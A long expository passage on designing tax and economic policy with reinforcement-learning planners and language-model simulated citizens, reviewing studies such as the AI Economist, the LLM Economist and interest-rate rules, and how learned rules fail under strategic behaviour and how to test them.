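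A smaller trial of the same task gives more reason for caution. With the same model and the same household finances, the 50 per cent increase in the limit raised average spending by 17,148 yuan when the question was in English and by 1,194 yuan when it was in Chinese. Simulating more households would make each figure more precise, but would not show which is closer to the truth.

### A forecast of China's 2018 tax cut

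Li and colleagues also tried to forecast spending around a real reform. In October 2018, China raised the monthly tax-free allowance on wages from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan and changed the brackets. Li and colleagues gave the models the pre-reform finances of 1,060 urban households and used them to simulate each household's spending from September to December, once with the tax cut and once without. They added the four simulated months to eight months at the household's earlier rate of spending and compared the total with its actual spending that year.

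In the version of the test shown here, the tax cut was worth an average of 221 yuan per household over those months. The "rational" household solves a standard saving problem exactly.

| Forecasting method | Average error in yearly spending (yuan) | Simulated effect of the tax cut on spending (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume spending stays as it was | 52,421 | none |
| Rational household | 53,128 | +250 |
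| 4-billion-parameter model | 53,990 | +503 |
| 9-billion-parameter model | 51,312 | −904 |
| 9-billion-parameter model, advised by the rational one | 53,104 | +193 |
| 421-million-parameter model | 72,430 | −2,006 |

The model with the lowest error predicted that people would cut their spending by 904 yuan when they received an extra 221 yuan. It also underestimated average spending by 20 per cent. Assuming that nothing would change gave the second-lowest error, lower than that of the rational-household model.

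This is possible because the errors are more than 200 times the size of the tax cut. A model can do well on yearly spending by guessing slightly better who spends a lot, whatever it predicts about the reform. Nobody can tell from this test which response in the last column is closest to the truth, because it had no comparison group of similar households that did not get the cut. Li and colleagues also could not rule out that some of these households' records were in the models' training data.

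A planner using the 9-billion-parameter model would conclude that tax cuts reduce spending. The model's accuracy score would give it no warning.

### Language models with biographies

When a rule is new and no records exist, a designer can describe it to a language model and ask how a particular person would react. This assumes that the model has learned from its training text how such a person behaves as well as how they talk.

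The LLM Economist simulates its whole society with census data and a language model. Karten and colleagues draw each worker's earning power from a curve fitted to the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, and add an age, a sex, an occupation and a short biography. One worker is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as "a punishment for success". Each characteristic matches the census on its own, but the combinations are only roughly realistic. All 100 workers run on the same small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

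At each step a worker chooses between 0 and 100 hours of work a week. The prompt reports how the last change in hours affected the worker's utility and suggests which way to move. In one version of the simulation, workers care only about income and effort. In the other, an unhappy worker also suffers a penalty:

$$u_i = \frac{\hat{z}_i^{\,1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - \psi\, l_i^{\,\delta} - (1 - s_i)\,\phi$$

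Here $\hat{z}_i$ is income after tax and rebate, $l_i$ is hours worked, and $\eta$, $\psi$ and $\delta$ are constants. The language model decides whether the persona is satisfied with the tax system ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = 0$). In one example, it decides that an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 is satisfied. The entrepreneur keeps 68 cents of the next dollar earned, against a target of 65, and pays 22 per cent in tax overall, against a limit of 25.

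Language models set the penalty $\phi$ large enough that a tax rate one bracket out of line would halve a worker's utility. In one run, the penalty reduced a typical worker's utility by about 30,000 units at the start and by almost nothing at the end. A planner can therefore raise measured welfare by finding taxes that the language model rates as acceptable, even if nobody earns more or works less. Such a gain does not show that real entrepreneurs would accept those taxes.

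The planner learns from the earlier results in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The prompt also includes instructions to try varied rates first and settle on a good one later. With both instructions, the planner reached 84.9 per cent of the best achievable welfare. This fell to 77.9 per cent without the instruction to explore and to 63.0 per cent without the instruction to settle.

The length of the tax year mattered about as much. When Karten and colleagues used longer tax years, they also ran longer tests, so the planner still had a reasonable number of attempts.

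| Steps in a tax year | Tax years in the run (approximate) | Share of best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 23 | 90.0% |

Workers need this time because they find their best hours by trial and error, one attempt per step. After a tax change, their utility kept improving for about 120 steps.

In the one-citizen example, a short tax year can lead the planner to set the tax too high. Suppose the citizen starts at an income of 1, with no tax, and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the best response at each step. After 8 steps the citizen has closed 57 per cent of the original gap, so income is $1 - 0.57t$ and the planner's payoff appears to be $t - 1.57t^2$. The planner therefore chooses a rate of about 0.32 and expects a payoff of 0.159. Once the citizen has fully adjusted, the payoff is 0.116, compared with 0.125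 at the correct rate of 0.25.

Karten and colleagues call each simulation step a day, but their prompts determine how quickly the simulated citizens adjust. Real taxpayers can take years to adjust, as the Pakistani tax records suggest, so the figure of 128 is not a reliable guide to how often a government can safely change its taxes.

When workers could be dissatisfied, the learned taxes scored 93 per cent above the current US schedule, and a Saez-type schedule scored 114 per cent above it. A Saez-type schedule also scored higher than the learned taxes in the version with purely rational workers and three brackets. These comparisons do not support the improvement over Saez described in the abstract of the LLM Economist paper. However, the Saez schedules had the advantage of starting from the planner's own solution.

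In another experiment, the workers voted each year on whether to keep or replace the planner after reading the candidates' platforms. With three workers, two kept electing each other and left the third about 25 per cent worse off. With 100, the workers replaced the planner almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of the winner's taxes. Karten and colleagues suggest that voting softens the Lucas critique because the rules evolve with the economy. This seems doubtful, since more frequent rule changes make it more important to predict people's responses correctly.

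*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar system with a fuller economy. It simulates 50 language-model households for 120 months, with prices, wages and interest rates that respond to what the households do. Each household chooses how much to work and spend, and reviews its past decisions every quarter. Another language model sets taxes, aiming for a high product of equality and average wealth. Its taxes did about as well as the Saez and US taxes for the first 40 months, and better after that. The economy without taxes did worst on both equality and wealth, and had unemployment above 10 per cent. Redistribution apparently makes people richer on average in this simulation, which gives an active planner an advantage.

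Both projects evaluate their planners in simulation. Karten and colleagues checked their workers' starting incomes against census data, but this does not show that the workers respond realistically to a tax rise.

### How closely simulated people match real ones

In the most encouraging comparison, the language model had a great deal of information about each person. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) describes a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulated version of each from the interview. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a large American social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. So if someone repeats 80 per cent of their own answers, the simulation gets 68 per cent right. Hullman and colleagues cite another project that reached 88 per cent on behavioural economics experiments.

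Most policy simulations use far less data about each citizen, and the results are worse. Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated survey answers can match broad averages but vary too little and shift when the wording of the prompt changes (cited in Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026, *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*). Language models also tend to give favourable ratings. When Das and colleagues had 3,200 simulated Canadians rate 20 government policies on artificial intelligence, 99.5 per cent of the support ratings were favourable. They present these results as exploratory accounts of how people might reason, not as estimates of Canadian opinion.

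Newer models still have this problem. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, put eight policy questions to 640 simulated Koreans and compared the answers with two national surveys. With GPT-6-sol, their main model, the simulated share choosing each position differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points within demographic groups. For instance, every simulated citizen preferred flexible working to higher parental-leave pay, but only 61 per cent of real respondents did. Five other models had errors of about the same size.

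Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers 4 to 8 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 per cent for two simulated people. The simulation also failed to reproduce the differences between groups. Where one group in the survey favoured a policy more than another group did, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. Adding a full life story to the basic demographic facts did not help.

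This lack of variety is a serious problem for a planner, because near-identical citizens would hide the kind of differences that made the Kenyan formulas inaccurate.

Xia and colleagues tested whether a language model predicts people's survey answers better when told what makes a policy hard for them to act on, such as paperwork, disruption or fear of a rent increase. They used a survey of 1,068 Dutch tenants about energy-saving renovations, with answers on a five-point scale. GPT-3.5-turbo matched 24.8 per cent of the answers exactly without this information and 31.3 per cent with it. The best of several small models they trained on part of the survey reached 37.0 per cent.

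That result is less impressive than it looks. Xia and colleagues report that 36.0 per cent of the real answers were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored about as well, with an average error of about 0.91 points on the scale, compared with 0.87 for their best model. The survey asked tenants what they cared and worried about, but a housing ministry would need to know whether a tenant later agrees to a renovation.

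### Predicting how people change

A few studies come closer to the planner's problem because they compare people before and after an event that affects them. In 2017 South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The panel answered a survey, studied material from both sides, deliberated for three days and answered again. Jang and colleagues used the original survey records to build 498 simulated panellists with each of six language models, then took them through shorter versions of the same stages.

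Among real panellists who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 per cent after they had studied the material and 59.2 per cent at the end. In the six simulated panels, initial support ranged from 29 to 89 per cent. Reading summaries of the arguments lowered support in five of them, and all six ended with a majority for stopping construction. The simulated discussions looked good, with panellists giving reasons and replying to one another. But when the panellists could not see each other's contributions, their final views were much the same.

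All the models had memorised the real panel's decision, but giving the plant a fictional name made little difference, so memorisation does not explain the failure. Telling the simulated panellists their real counterparts' first answers brought the final result closer to the real one, mostly because they then kept those answers. A developer who saw only the final figure might mistake this for a successful simulation of deliberation.

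Language models have also been compared with people in their reactions to red tape. Researchers in Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China had put volunteers through an administrative procedure, with or without pointless delays and paperwork, and read their emotions from their faces. In *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with four language models and 200 simulated people in each place. Two of the models correctly picked anger, frustration and confusion as the Germans' main reactions. None of the models put fear in the top three for mainland China, where it was one of the volunteers' three main reactions. Describing the local culture to the model rarely helped. The test covers a single scenario in a university, and it measures emotions, which may not predict whether citizens comply.

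Koaik and colleagues used a language model to predict how much people in the United Arab Emirates moved around during the COVID-19 pandemic. They adjusted the model's answers to fit a year of mobile-phone data, then tested the predictions on later dates. The average error was 20.7 per cent lower than a standard statistical method's. All of that gain came from visits to workplaces, and across the other five categories the error was about 18 per cent higher than the standard method's. The test used ten simulated people and ten dates.

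Koaik and colleagues tested how the model responded to stricter or looser restrictions. On a day when the real strictness index was 90 out of 100, 93 per cent of people in the model stayed at home. With the index set to 60, 73 per cent stayed at home, and with it set to 100, 95 per cent did. They counted this as a success because stricter rules kept more people at home, with smaller effects near the top of the index, but any sensible hand-written formula would pass the same check.

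The best evidence that language models can predict how people respond to a change comes from experiments in psychology and management, which measure how responses differ when the researcher changes something. Hullman and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues repeated 156 of these experiments with simulated participants. The simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But the simulated participants also showed significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where real people had shown none. In that study and another covering 70 survey experiments, the simulated effects also tended to be too large. A planner trained on such simulated citizens would encounter strong reactions to rules that real people would ignore.

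### A test worth passing

To judge a simulation by its predictions of change, let $D_j$ be the real effect on behaviour of rule change $j$ and $\hat{D}_j$ the simulated effect. One reasonable score is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_j (\hat{D}_j - D_j)^2}{\sum_j D_j^2}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts nobody ever reacts scores 0. A model that scores below 0 should not be used to train a planner. Suppose the Chinese tax cut actually raised spending by 150 yuan. The rational household would then score 0.56, and the 9-billion-parameter model, which had the lowest error on yearly spending, would score about −48.

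For the score to be informative, the real effects should come from experiments that assign rules at random, or from reforms with a good comparison group. The outcome should be something people do, such as earning, spending or applying for a benefit. The builders should fix the model and publish its predictions before the results exist, and compare those predictions with the ones from a plain elasticity and from assuming no response.

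Older data can provide a first test. A model builder could train a model on the Kenyan participants' ordinary weeks and try to predict their phone use under the payment rules. Pakistan's 2008 reform offers a similar check, because a model that had merely copied the clusters below the old tax notches would wrongly predict that they remain after the reform. But both studies are public, so their results may be in a language model's training data. England's surcharge on expensive homes, due in 2028, would be a cleaner test if model builders published their forecasts of house prices near the thresholds beforehand.

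Hullman and colleagues recommend combining simulated people with a smaller number of real ones. In its simplest form, this method takes the average prediction for a large simulated sample and corrects it by the model's average error on the real sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_k) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's prediction, $\tilde{x}_k$ describes simulated person $k$, and $y_i$ is what real person $i$ did. Suppose the model predicts that 60 per cent of 10,000 simulated tenants would accept a renovation. For 500 real tenants who received the offer, it predicted that 58 per cent would accept, but only 45 per cent did. The corrected estimate is 47 per cent. If the real tenants are a fair sample, the correction removes the model's bias, and if the predictions are good, the estimate is more precise than one based on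 the 500 real tenants alone.

This method works only if the real people face the new rule. The model's error may be different under the new rule, so a correction measured under the old one may not fix it. A government therefore still has to run a trial, although the method makes the trial cheaper.

### Where language-model citizens are most useful

The best argument for these simulations is that they can suggest reactions to a rule that its designers never considered, which doesn't require accurate forecasts. A language model can read a draft rule as people will receive it, including its exceptions and confusing paragraphs. In Das and colleagues' study, almost all the simulated Canadians supported free training in artificial intelligence, but those with no experience of digital devices rarely expected to benefit. They cited the cost of taking part and rights that would be hard to use in practice.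 A ministry can ask real people whether points like these are true. Jang and colleagues also see more promise in using simulated debates to find arguments than to predict opinion, although they had no data on real people's arguments to test this.

For a planner, the same ability could help with missing actions. Before training, a programmer could show a language model the draft tax rules and ask it to answer as many different taxpayers and their accountants, saying how each would cut their tax bill. Tax officials could strike out the impossible answers. The programmer could then add the rest, such as setting up a company or not reporting cash, to the actions available to payoff-maximising workers. The size of each response would still have to come from evidence about people, but the planner would at least train against workers who can hide their income.

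## Testing how the learned rule fails under strategic behaviour

Zheng and colleagues claim five advantages for the AI Economist, the first being that it escapes the Lucas critique. If that were true without qualification, a good score in the simulator would be nearly enough reason to recommend a tax schedule.

The simulated workers adapt to each new tax, but Lucas's objection still applies to the assumptions that determine how they adapt. The programmers chose the workers' goal, their 50 possible actions and what they can observe, and all three stay fixed when the tax changes. If real people have different goals, options or information, they will respond to a new tax differently from the simulated workers.

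The programmers also adjusted some of these settings, including the workers' skills, their dislike of work and the value they place on extra coins, until four workers under US federal taxes had roughly the US income distribution of 2018. Other settings might have matched that distribution equally well but implied different responses to a new tax. In the one-citizen example, an income of 0.75 at a tax rate of 0.25 is consistent with an elasticity of either 1 or 0.5. If the rate rises to 0.5, the citizen earns 0.5 if the elasticity is 1 and 0.61 if it is 0.5.

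Zheng and colleagues defend modelling workers as perfectly rational by arguing that taxes involve high stakes and people face them repeatedly. Pakistan's tax records are evidence against this argument, since most wage earners just above a notch stayed there even though they could have taken home more by earning less.

The paper is more cautious elsewhere, saying that the simulation is not grounded in real data, leaves out many of the choices people have, and uses simple goals. It adds that its conclusions are not meant for the real world. It also distinguishes *tax gaming* (earning different amounts in different years to pay less tax) from *tax evasion* (not reporting income). The simulated workers could do only the first.

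### Moving income between years

High-earning workers learned to game the tax without being programmed to. They concentrated their work in some years and earned less in others, and so paid less tax than if they had earned the same average income every year.

Under the learned schedule, people could lower their tax by concentrating their income in one year, because rates were highest on middle incomes. Suppose the rate is 60 per cent on income between 39 and 160 coins and 20 per cent on everything else. Someone who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 80.4 coins a year, or 160.8 in total. Someone who earns nothing in the first year and 320 coins in the second pays 112.4 in total, because they pay the 60 per cent rate in only one year.

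If rates only ever rise with income, this trick backfires. With 20 per cent up to 160 coins and 60 per cent above, the steady earner pays 64 over the two years and the uneven one pays 128. In general, when marginal rates never fall, the tax $T$ satisfies

$$\frac{T(z_1) + T(z_2)}{2} \;\geq\; T\!\left(\frac{z_1+z_2}{2}\right)$$

so an even income gives the lowest bill. Zheng and colleagues accordingly saw no gaming under the US federal schedule, whose rates rise throughout.

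Gaming reduced the learned schedule's revenue, but that schedule still raised more than the others. Workers could game the tax during training, so the planner learned rates that worked well despite gaming, but it was not trained on evasion.

### An elasticity of 0.87 or 3

Zheng and colleagues also tried to estimate the workers' elasticity as an economist would. They trained workers under a range of flat taxes and fitted a line to the results:

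$$\log Z = e \,\log(1-\tau) + \text{constant}$$

where $Z$ is the workers' total income, $\tau$ is the flat rate and the slope $e$ is the elasticity. With four workers, the slope was about 0.87. They then put a range of elasticities into the Saez formula, trained workers under each of the resulting taxes and measured social welfare. Welfare was highest at an elasticity of about 3, whichever of the two objectives they used.

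The gap between elasticities of 0.87 and 3 is large enough to cut the top tax rate by more than half. With Britain's $\alpha$ of 1.70, the formula for the top rate gives 40 per cent at the lower elasticity and 16 per cent at the higher one.

Zheng and colleagues think interactions between workers are a key reason for the gap. The Saez formula includes only the change in a high earner's own income and leaves out the loss to the gatherers who sell that person wood and stone. A higher elasticity lowers the rates the formula gives, which probably compensates for the missing effect on the poor. The regression could not have isolated this effect, because everyone's rate changed at once.

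An elasticity of 3 is the setting that does the least harm when the formula leaves something out, not a better measurement of how the workers respond. A treasury could not find it in tax records, and could hardly try a dozen tax schedules on the country to see which elasticity worked best. It could search in a simulator, but the answer would then depend on how accurately the simulator models who trades with whom.

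### How learned rules fail

The most obvious way the rule could fail is that people respond in a way the simulator leaves out. Workers in Gather-Trade-Build can't evade tax or leave the map, and they can't relabel income because they have only one kind. Each of these responses would show up differently in the data after the rule took effect. If people evade tax, reported income falls but spending or employers' wage records do not. If high earners emigrate, fewer of them file returns. If people relabel income, one kind shrinks while another, more lightly taxed kind grows by a similar amount.

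Lobbying is harder to simulate because it changes the rule itself. A few people who stand to lose a lot may find it cheaper to pay for an exemption than to change how they work. Lobbying shows up as a growing list of exceptions that help small groups. A programmer could model it by letting simulated citizens spend money for a chance to lower the tax rate in their own bracket.

The simulator may also give people the wrong preferences. Real people may care about status, dislike a tax they think unfair, or value their time differently from the way the programmer assumed. Before adoption, the warning sign is that the learned rule changes a lot when the programmer slightly changes the simulated citizens' goals. After adoption, the sign is that people respond in the expected ways but more or less strongly than the simulator predicted.

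Citizens may also coordinate, and an exploitability test can miss this because it usually measures only what one participant could gain alone. Its result can be zero even when a group could gain by acting together. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated bidders who learned by trial and error in repeated auctions. They colluded more often when the winner paid their own bid than when the winner paid the second-highest bid. When winners pay their own bid, a bidder needs to beat the others by only one step, which makes it easier for everyone to return to low bids after someone has tried a higher one. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the auctions more competitive. What a government publishes about citizens' behaviour may therefore affect whether they coordinate. A builder can test for coordination by rewarding a group of simulated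 citizens for their combined income and checking whether they find a way to exploit the rule.

Another failure comes from the planner's search. Every simulator scores some rules too high and others too low, and a planner that picks the highest-scoring rule tends to pick one that is scored too high. Suppose 1,000 rules are equally good, and the simulator's error for each is random with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring rule will then look about 3.2 points better than it is. Reinforcement learning compares far more rules than that. The sign of this failure is that the score keeps rising in the training simulator but stalls or falls in a different one.

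Finally, Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will be used for training may try to sway the resulting policy. In the one-citizen example, suppose the planner charges a trial rate of 0.2 to learn how the citizen responds. An honest citizen earns 0.8, and the planner then chooses a rate of 0.25. A citizen who deliberately earns only 0.6 during the trial seems twice as responsive, so the planner chooses 0.167.

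A citizen who pretends loses 0.02 during the trial but gains 0.066 in every later period from the lower rate, unless retraining reveals the mistake. One taxpayer among millions has too little influence on the estimate to gain from pretending, but a large company, a trade association or a local government may have enough. Analysts can check for pretending by comparing behaviour during the trial with records that nobody had a reason to distort, such as the household surveys that helped to expose the manipulation of Colombia's poverty score.

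### A test procedure

The first step is to freeze what the planner has learned, so that it cannot adapt to the test. If the planner resets the rates every year, the builder should freeze the policy that chooses them but still let the rates change.

The next step is to train new simulated citizens from scratch under the frozen rule, with actions that the original ones lacked. Suppose the citizen in the earlier example can now hide an amount $x$ of income at a cost of $x^2/2k$, where a larger $k$ means that hiding is easier. The citizen maximises

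$$z - t(z-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 - \frac{x^2}{2k}$$

which gives an income of $z = 1-t$, as before, of which the citizen hides $x = kt$. The government's payoff, $t(z-x) - t^2$, becomes

$$t - (2+k)\,t^2$$

A planner trained on citizens who could not hide income would have chosen a rate of 0.25. The table compares that rate with a more cautious one.

| Tax rate | No hiding ($k=0$) | Some hiding ($k=1$) | Easy hiding ($k=2$) |
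|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rate, 0.25 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Cautious rate, 0.15 | 0.1050 | 0.0825 | 0.0600 |
| Best rate for each case | 0.1250 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

The learned rate is best if the original simulator was right, but if hiding is easy, it raises no more than the cost of taxing. The cautious rate gives up 16 per cent of the payoff in the first case and stays close to the best payoff in the other two, so a government that does not know $k$ has good reason to prefer it.

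The builder can also search directly for behaviour that breaks the rule. Tacchetti and colleagues think it may well be possible to train a participant that seriously disrupts a learned mechanism, much as small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. Zhao, Trott and colleagues point out that a robust rule has to anticipate the worst strategic responses, which are NP-hard to find in general. They prove that a quick method exists for "smooth" games, a class in which theorists can put a bound on how much selfish behaviour harms the group. The method uses learners that end up doing about as well as they would have by always playing the best single action in hindsight. The builder would have to check whether a given tax system belongs to this class.

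Citizens given more actions are still skilled maximisers, so the builder should also test the rule with other models of behaviour, in which citizens follow a measured elasticity, learn slowly, or copy recorded choices. Each of these models will fail to capture some behaviour. Tacchetti and colleagues note that models which imitate past behaviour miss sudden shifts by a whole group, such as when enough people own telephones that everyone else wants one.

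The builder then varies the numbers in each model, such as the elasticity, speed of response and ease of hiding, within ranges that fit the evidence. The builder should vary several at once, because a rule may withstand each error alone but fail when two occur together.

Luck can hide the results of all these comparisons. A simulated economy may do well because of its starting conditions or its random shocks, whatever the tax. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, recommends running both rules with the same random seeds, so that they face the same luck, and averaging the differences. With $n$ seeds, the variance of the estimated difference is

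$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \text{Var}_{\text{independent}} - \frac{2}{n}\,\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0)$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the outcomes under the two rules. The more closely the outcomes rise and fall together from seed to seed, the more precise the comparison becomes.

Sharma used an extended version of the TaxAI simulator to compare a planner that could pay everyone a basic income with one that could not, running both on the same 22 seeds. When the planners aimed for both growth and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth by 0.039, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the runs as independent would have widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, and Sharma could not have ruled out that the basic income made no difference. Matching the precision of the 44 paired runs would have taken roughly 900 independent ones.

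Pairing can make a comparison less precise if the seeds that favour one rule tend to hurt the other. Sharma also suspects that training in this simulator settled into one of a few distinct tax regimes, depending on the seed. If so, the average difference may not describe any of them, and the builder should also look at each seed's result.

A learned rule should also have to beat a simple rule that the builder has tuned with equal care. Zheng and colleagues tuned the Saez tax this way by searching for the elasticity at which it performed best. Using the regression estimate of 0.87 instead would have overstated their planner's advantage.

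The last step is to report the worst result along with the average. The builder has to limit the range of cases, since any rule will fail in a sufficiently extreme one. If hiding income were free, for instance, no income tax would raise anything. The builder has to set this range before testing, because choosing it after seeing the results would make it easy to drop cases where the rule failed.

### Interest-rate rules in eleven other models

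Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, carried out much of such a procedure for central banking. Their planner sets an interest rate each quarter after observing inflation and the output gap (the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level). It tries to minimise a loss, which is the average of inflation's squared distance from 2 per cent and the output gap's squared distance from zero.

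Hinterlang and Tänzer built two simulators from the same American data for 1987 to 2007, one with linear equations and the other with neural networks, which fit the data better. The planner learned separate rules in each. They then replayed the period in each simulator under the learned rules and under two well-known simple ones. The Taylor rule responds moderately to both inflation and output, and the balanced-approach rule responds twice as strongly to output as the Taylor rule does.

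| Interest-rate rule | Loss in the linear simulator | Loss in the neural-network simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Actual US interest rates | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Balanced-approach rule | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Best linear rule learned in that simulator | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Best nonlinear rule learned in that simulator | none | 1.04 |

The balanced-approach rule performs worst in one simulator but is the better of the two simple rules in the other. The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. In the neural-network simulator, the best linear rule cuts the loss by 38 per cent compared with actual interest rates, but by only 9 per cent compared with the balanced-approach rule.

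Two simulators fitted to the same twenty years of data produce different rules. When inflation is 4 per cent and output is normal, the best linear rule from the linear simulator sets the interest rate at 11.3 per cent, while the one from the neural-network simulator sets it at 6.3 per cent.

This is partly because, in the neural-network simulator, a higher interest rate raises inflation when output is below normal, the opposite of what central banks expect. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that the network learned this from the 1990s, when inflation fell, partly because computers were getting cheaper, while output was recovering. In this simulator, the Taylor rule sets off a spiral in which higher rates raise inflation and reduce output. A planner trained there can lower its loss by reacting gently to inflation, and its rule probably reflects the simulator's unusual response to interest rates.

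Hinterlang and Tänzer accept that the Lucas critique applies to both simulators, but they expect the effect to be small because the rules they compare differ little from what the Federal Reserve was already doing. To check, they tested their linear rules in eleven published models of the economy. In most of these, households and firms have rational expectations, meaning they know the new rule and work out its consequences. The learned rules did better than the simple ones on average, but one rule, learned in the neural-network simulator and using only current inflation and output, did worst at stabilising inflation, a weakness that its training score did not show. Hinterlang and Tänzer attribute this to the rule's weak response to inflation.

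The claim that the Lucas critique does not apply in the eleven models is too strong for at least one of them, in which behaviour depends only on the past. In the others, people understand every new rule at once. Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, propose simulated households that learn by trial and error as a general way to represent people with limited understanding. A further test could use such households, because a rule that keeps the economy stable when everyone forecasts perfectly may not do so while people are still learning.

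The nonlinear rules, which had the lowest losses in training, were not tested in the eleven models because those models work only with linear rules. One nonlinear rule sets a lower interest rate when inflation is above target and output is above normal than when output is normal, although an overheating economy usually calls for a higher rate. Hinterlang and Tänzer think the planner may never have encountered such conditions in training. A builder can look for this kind of fault without a simulator by listing what the rule would do in situations that are rare in the data and asking whether an expert can defend those choices.

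### The pandemic version of the AI Economist

Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, applied the AI Economist to COVID-19 in the United States. The federal government learns how much to pay citizens each day, and the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., learn how strict to make their restrictions. Citizens do not learn. In each state, the rate at which the virus spreads depends linearly on how strict the restrictions were 29 days earlier, and unemployment depends on past changes in restrictions. Trott and colleagues fitted both relationships to 2020 data.

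The learned policies were stricter at first than those of real governments and were relaxed sooner. In the simulation, this led to fewer deaths and higher average unemployment. National welfare, a weighted sum of health and economic scores, was 4.7 per cent higher than under the real policies, and 33 of the 51 local governments also did better by their own measures.

The Lucas critique applies here because the model represents the public's response with fitted parameters that stay the same whatever the governments do. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that a given level of restrictions always has the same effect in their model, whereas real people might comply less with a second lockdown than with the first. The two-level training doesn't address this problem, because it covers only how states react to federal payments.

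The learned policies were tested with restrictions up to 15 per cent more or less effective against the virus, and up to 50 per cent more or less damaging to employment. They kept their advantage in most combinations and lost it in some of the extreme ones. This is useful evidence about how the policies perform when the model misjudges the size of the response. It doesn't test for fatigue, which would weaken the response over time rather than by 15 per cent throughout. The 15 per cent range also looks narrow, given that the model explained only 35 per cent of the variation in deaths between January and April 2021.

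The federal payments show how a mistaken objective can shape a learned policy. Real governments paid out $630 billion, while the learned policy paid an average of $35 billion. For national welfare, the economic score depends on

$$\text{production} + (1-c)\times\text{payments}$$

where $c$, the cost of borrowing a dollar, is at least 1. A payment can therefore never raise the national economic score directly, however badly the people who receive it need the money. Its only use to the federal planner is to persuade states to accept stricter measures. When Trott and colleagues made the federal government care four times as much about health relative to the economy, average payments rose to $4.4 trillion. A finance ministry that saw only the $35 billion might conclude that most of the real support had been wasted.

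The learned policies are simple enough for a reader to see which inputs drive them. One input is the date, and the policies relax restrictions as time passes, independently of their response to infections and vaccinations. Every simulated pandemic begins on 22 March 2020 and vaccines always arrive the following January, so the date is a good guide to what comes next in the simulation but would be a poor one in another pandemic. Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner might want to limit the policy's use of the date.

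The comparison with real governments is also biased towards the learned policies, because they were trained on data from all of 2020 and then applied in the simulation from March of that year. Trott and colleagues defend this as a substitute for the expert knowledge a government would have. A fairer comparison would be with a simple rule fitted to the same data, such as one that tightens restrictions when infections pass a threshold. The researchers do not endorse using their policies in the real world.

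### What a pass leaves unproved

A rule that passes every test has been shown to work only against the responses its testers thought to include. The tests are not a random sample of everything people might do, so nobody can estimate the probability of a response they left out. Colombia's designers might have tested their poverty score against families who lied about their televisions and still missed manipulation by mayors seeking votes.

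Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when the models are not independent. Of the eleven that Hinterlang and Tänzer used, two are extensions of a third, and most assume rational expectations. If that assumption is wrong, the models that share it can all be wrong in the same direction.

The tests also do not show how likely each case is. In the hiding example, they show that the learned rate fails when $k$ is 2, but not whether $k$ is 2 in the country concerned. Finding out requires evidence on what people do when they face the rule, including whether they understand it well enough to respond.

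## Trying learned rules on real people

Researchers have tried several learned rules on paid volunteers, mostly in online games that last less than an hour. The games are far simpler than a tax system, but human players can misread instructions, get in each other's way and try things that no simulated citizen did.

### A tax schedule in a five-minute game

In an early version of their work, from 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested a tax schedule that their planner had learned in simulation on people, without retraining it. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and built a pool of about 300 who had played practice games that did not mention tax. A session took about half an hour and paid $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on the player's own utility, for a total of roughly $20 an hour.

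Players controlled the workers in Gather-Trade-Build in groups of four. Each session had four games in random order, one each under the learned schedule, the Saez tax, US federal rates and no tax. The screen showed the tax schedule and the player's current rate. It also showed how many more houses it would be profitable to build that tax year, which left players less to work out for themselves.

Zheng and colleagues had to simplify the game. They tried several trading screens, found none easy enough to use, and removed trade. Only building counted as labour. Each game lasted five minutes, with tax years of 30 seconds. People produced less than the simulated workers had, so the researchers cut the income thresholds to a third of their original values. They also replaced the planner, which could change its rates every year, with one fixed schedule from a simulation that had gone well. The schedule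 had unusually high rates on middle incomes.

The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez tax and the US rates on equality times productivity, and only its advantage over having no tax was statistically significant. Learned taxes had beaten the Saez tax by 16 per cent on this measure in the 2020 simulations. The learned schedule did significantly better than all three alternatives on average utility weighted towards the poor.

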